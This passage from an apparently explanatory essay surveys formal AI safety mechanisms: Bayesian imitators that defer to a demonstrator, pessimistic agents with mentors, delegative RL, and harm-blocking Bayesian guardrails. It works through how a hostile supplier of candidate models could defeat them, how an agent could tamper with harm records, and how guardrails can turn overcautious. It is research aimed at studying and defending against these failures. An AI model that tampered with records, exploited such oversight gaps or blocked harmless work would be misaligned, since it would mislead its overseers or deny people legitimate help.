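The chance that it ever drops out is therefore at most α/w. For w = 0.4 and α = 0.001, this is 0.25%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the chance of asking in a round, the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is at most

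|A| × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so θ must shrink towards zero. But for two actions and the values above, the limit is 144 billion, which leaves room for a very long period of constant questions.

In a simulation, the imitator asked much less often than this bound allows. It took over part of a travel agent's job, choosing four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. It had about half a million candidates and used α = 10^(−14). It asked an average of 487 times over 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

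Their bound on unlikely events assumes that the environment reacts the same way whoever chooses the action. While the true model is plausible, the imitator's own probability for any action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator, which happens with probability θ, adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator alone. If the chances of asking add up to no more than 3 over a run, any event is at most e³, or about 20, times as likely as under the demonstrator.

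The general theorem has to allow for far more questions. For two actions, 1,000 rounds and the values above, it limits a disaster's probability to 1% only if the demonstrator would cause the disaster with probability below about e^(−2,400,000). An event that the demonstrator would never cause still has probability zero, as long as the true model stays plausible. Cohen and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of their approach that the truth must be one of the candidates and that α is difficult to choose.

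### A pessimist with a mentor

An imitator may never do better than its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to a reward-seeking agent. The agent selects its most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

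In the dam example, only the copy would be in the set if β were 0.5, and the engineer would keep the spillway shut. With β = 0.95, both models are in the set. The worst-case loss is then 9,500 if she keeps the spillway shut and 5,000 if she opens it, so she opens it.

A pessimistic agent is reluctant to try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. To decide when, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the long run, its reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be, and its chance of deferring tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes.

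Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a given limit on complexity, the probability that the agent is the one to cause it is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true environment's prior weight and c is a constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad.

The proof uses a candidate that copies the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The punishing environment in the dogmatic prior works the same way, but here the candidate protects the agent. The constant c is this copy's prior weight divided by the true environment's. While the copy is in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

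This requires the agent to be extremely cautious. If describing the event adds 20 bits to a program, c is about a millionth. For w = 0.4, the agent must then consider models holding all but about four billionths of the total weight to limit the risk to 1%. A pessimistic agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

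### An adviser who avoids traps

In the earlier lever example, the agent could not work out by reasoning alone whether pulling the lever would be fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand such actions to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε in every situation, but it need not otherwise play well.

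Each of the agent's N candidates describes both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals, the agent draws one candidate at random by weight and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if every remaining candidate gives the adviser some chance of taking it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It permanently discards candidates whose weight falls below a threshold.

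Kosoy proves upper bounds on the agent's regret, meaning its average shortfall per round, and on the number of delegations. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, while the bound on delegations increases tenfold. Both bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of candidates, so padding a list of ten candidates to 1,000 makes them more than 1,000 times as large. The agent might also discard the true candidate by bad luck. With equal prior weights, the chance of this is at most N times the threshold for discarding a candidate.

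### A guardrail against harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the plausible set to an AI system that proposes actions. A guardrail blocks an action if any plausible theory puts the probability that it will cause harm above a threshold. The set follows the same rule as the imitator's. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true theory's. At the dam, a guardrail with a threshold of 50% would use the 95% estimate instead of the 38.6% average, so it would not allow the spillway to stay shut.

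One experiment tested the guardrail on simulated slot machines with ten arms, where a reward above a certain level made the machine explode. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories about which arms gave high rewards, so a 90% guarantee required α to be below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. The agent died often with α close to one, and at intermediate values the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear gain over averaging, and it didn't include candidates designed to mislead only late.

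Bengio and colleagues describe how a candidate that misleads only at a decisive moment can arise without a hostile supplier. Suppose the true theory predicts when harm occurs, and a false one predicts when someone records harm. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so accurate data cannot favour the true theory. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the false one. A small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set until the tampering starts, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if tampering is a harm under the true theory.

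A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes a predictor that withholds its answer when releasing it seems too likely to cause harm. The training data record most statements as claims that someone made, not as facts. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which the training does not reward.

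That argument gives little protection against a candidate that needs to be wrong only once, because it covers harms that require many coordinated errors. It also defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the unknown truth, and it assumes that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent. It therefore does not cover a supplier who distorts the posterior itself.

### What a hostile supplier can still do

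Agreement among the plausible candidates gives no protection if they all share the same error. A supplier who controls the whole list can omit the true model and make every candidate wrong on day 1,000. The supplier can also keep the true model out of the plausible set by adding many other candidates. When α is 0.001 and all the candidates have equal weights, the set can hold at most 1,000 of them. If the supplier adds 99,999 candidates to the true one, the true one may be outside the set at the decisive moment.

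If the true model does stay plausible, the supplier can no longer make the agent act on a false prediction that the true model contradicts. But it can still stop the agent from acting on its own by forcing it to ask a question. When α is 0.001, a dissenting candidate can do this with only about a thousandth of the true model's weight, whereas the copy needed nearly half of the total weight to change the decision at the dam by averaging.

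Dissenters can force only a limited number of questions, because they lose weight when the demonstrator answers. The following calculation, which is not from the papers, assumes that the true model predicts the demonstrator's actions with certainty. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.4 and the supplier divides the other 0.6 among dissenters. Each dissenter agrees with the true model until its chosen round, when it rules out the correct action. The agent then asks the demonstrator, whose answer reduces that dissenter's weight to zero. A dissenter needs a weight of at least 0.4α to be plausible, so the supplier can force at most 0.6/(0.4α) = 1.5/α questions this way.

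| α | Limit on the chance that the true model ever drops out | Most questions that certain dissenters can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025% | 15,000 |

The middle column shows Cohen and colleagues' general limit, which also covers unpredictable demonstrators. Dividing α by ten also divides this risk by ten, but it lets the supplier stop the agent ten times as often. The supplier also chooses the rounds in which the agent stops, so it can force questions when the demonstrator is asleep or a delay is harmful.

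A milder dissenter lasts longer but interrupts the agent less often. Suppose a dissenter starts with the same weight as the true model and always gives the correct action a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.001, the agent asks in 10% of rounds and drops the dissenter after 66 questions, or about 660 rounds. If the dissenter gives the correct action a probability of 0.99 instead, the agent asks in only 1% of rounds and drops it after 688 questions, or about 69,000 rounds.

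Cohen and colleagues suggest a training period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, so that the true model gains weight before the imitator acts alone. This works well if most of the false candidates soon make mistakes. They point out that it works badly if many candidates each disagree with the truth in only one round, because training then removes them one at a time. If a supplier provides candidates that disagree with the truth only after the training period, training doesn't reduce their weight relative to the true model.

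Dissenting theories lose weight only if something tests their predictions. In the earlier example of the two pumps, the farmer used only pump A, so she never tested the theory that pump B will explode. A guardrail with α = 0.001 would block pump B even if that theory had only 0.2% of the weight. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A mentor who used pump B would solve this case, but the agent would then depend on the mentor being available and honest.

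The malign-prior argument makes the choice of α much harder. In the discussion of Xu's essay, a commenter suggests that an AI could pause whenever its motives conflict. The reply is that it would then pause constantly, while an AI that tolerated some conflict would follow the malign hypotheses, because they might have astronomically more weight than the true one. If they have a billion times as much, α must be less than about 10^(−11) to keep the chance of losing the true model below 1%, and the limit on forced questions rises to about 10^20.

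With an ordinary list, the agent can keep the numbers manageable by limiting each supplier's total weight. If the supplier has a weight of 0.1 and the true model has 0.9, certain dissenters can force at most 111 questions at α = 0.001, and the true model has at most a 0.11% chance of ever dropping out. These bounds require the list to include the true model, or one that gives the same advice at the decisive moment.
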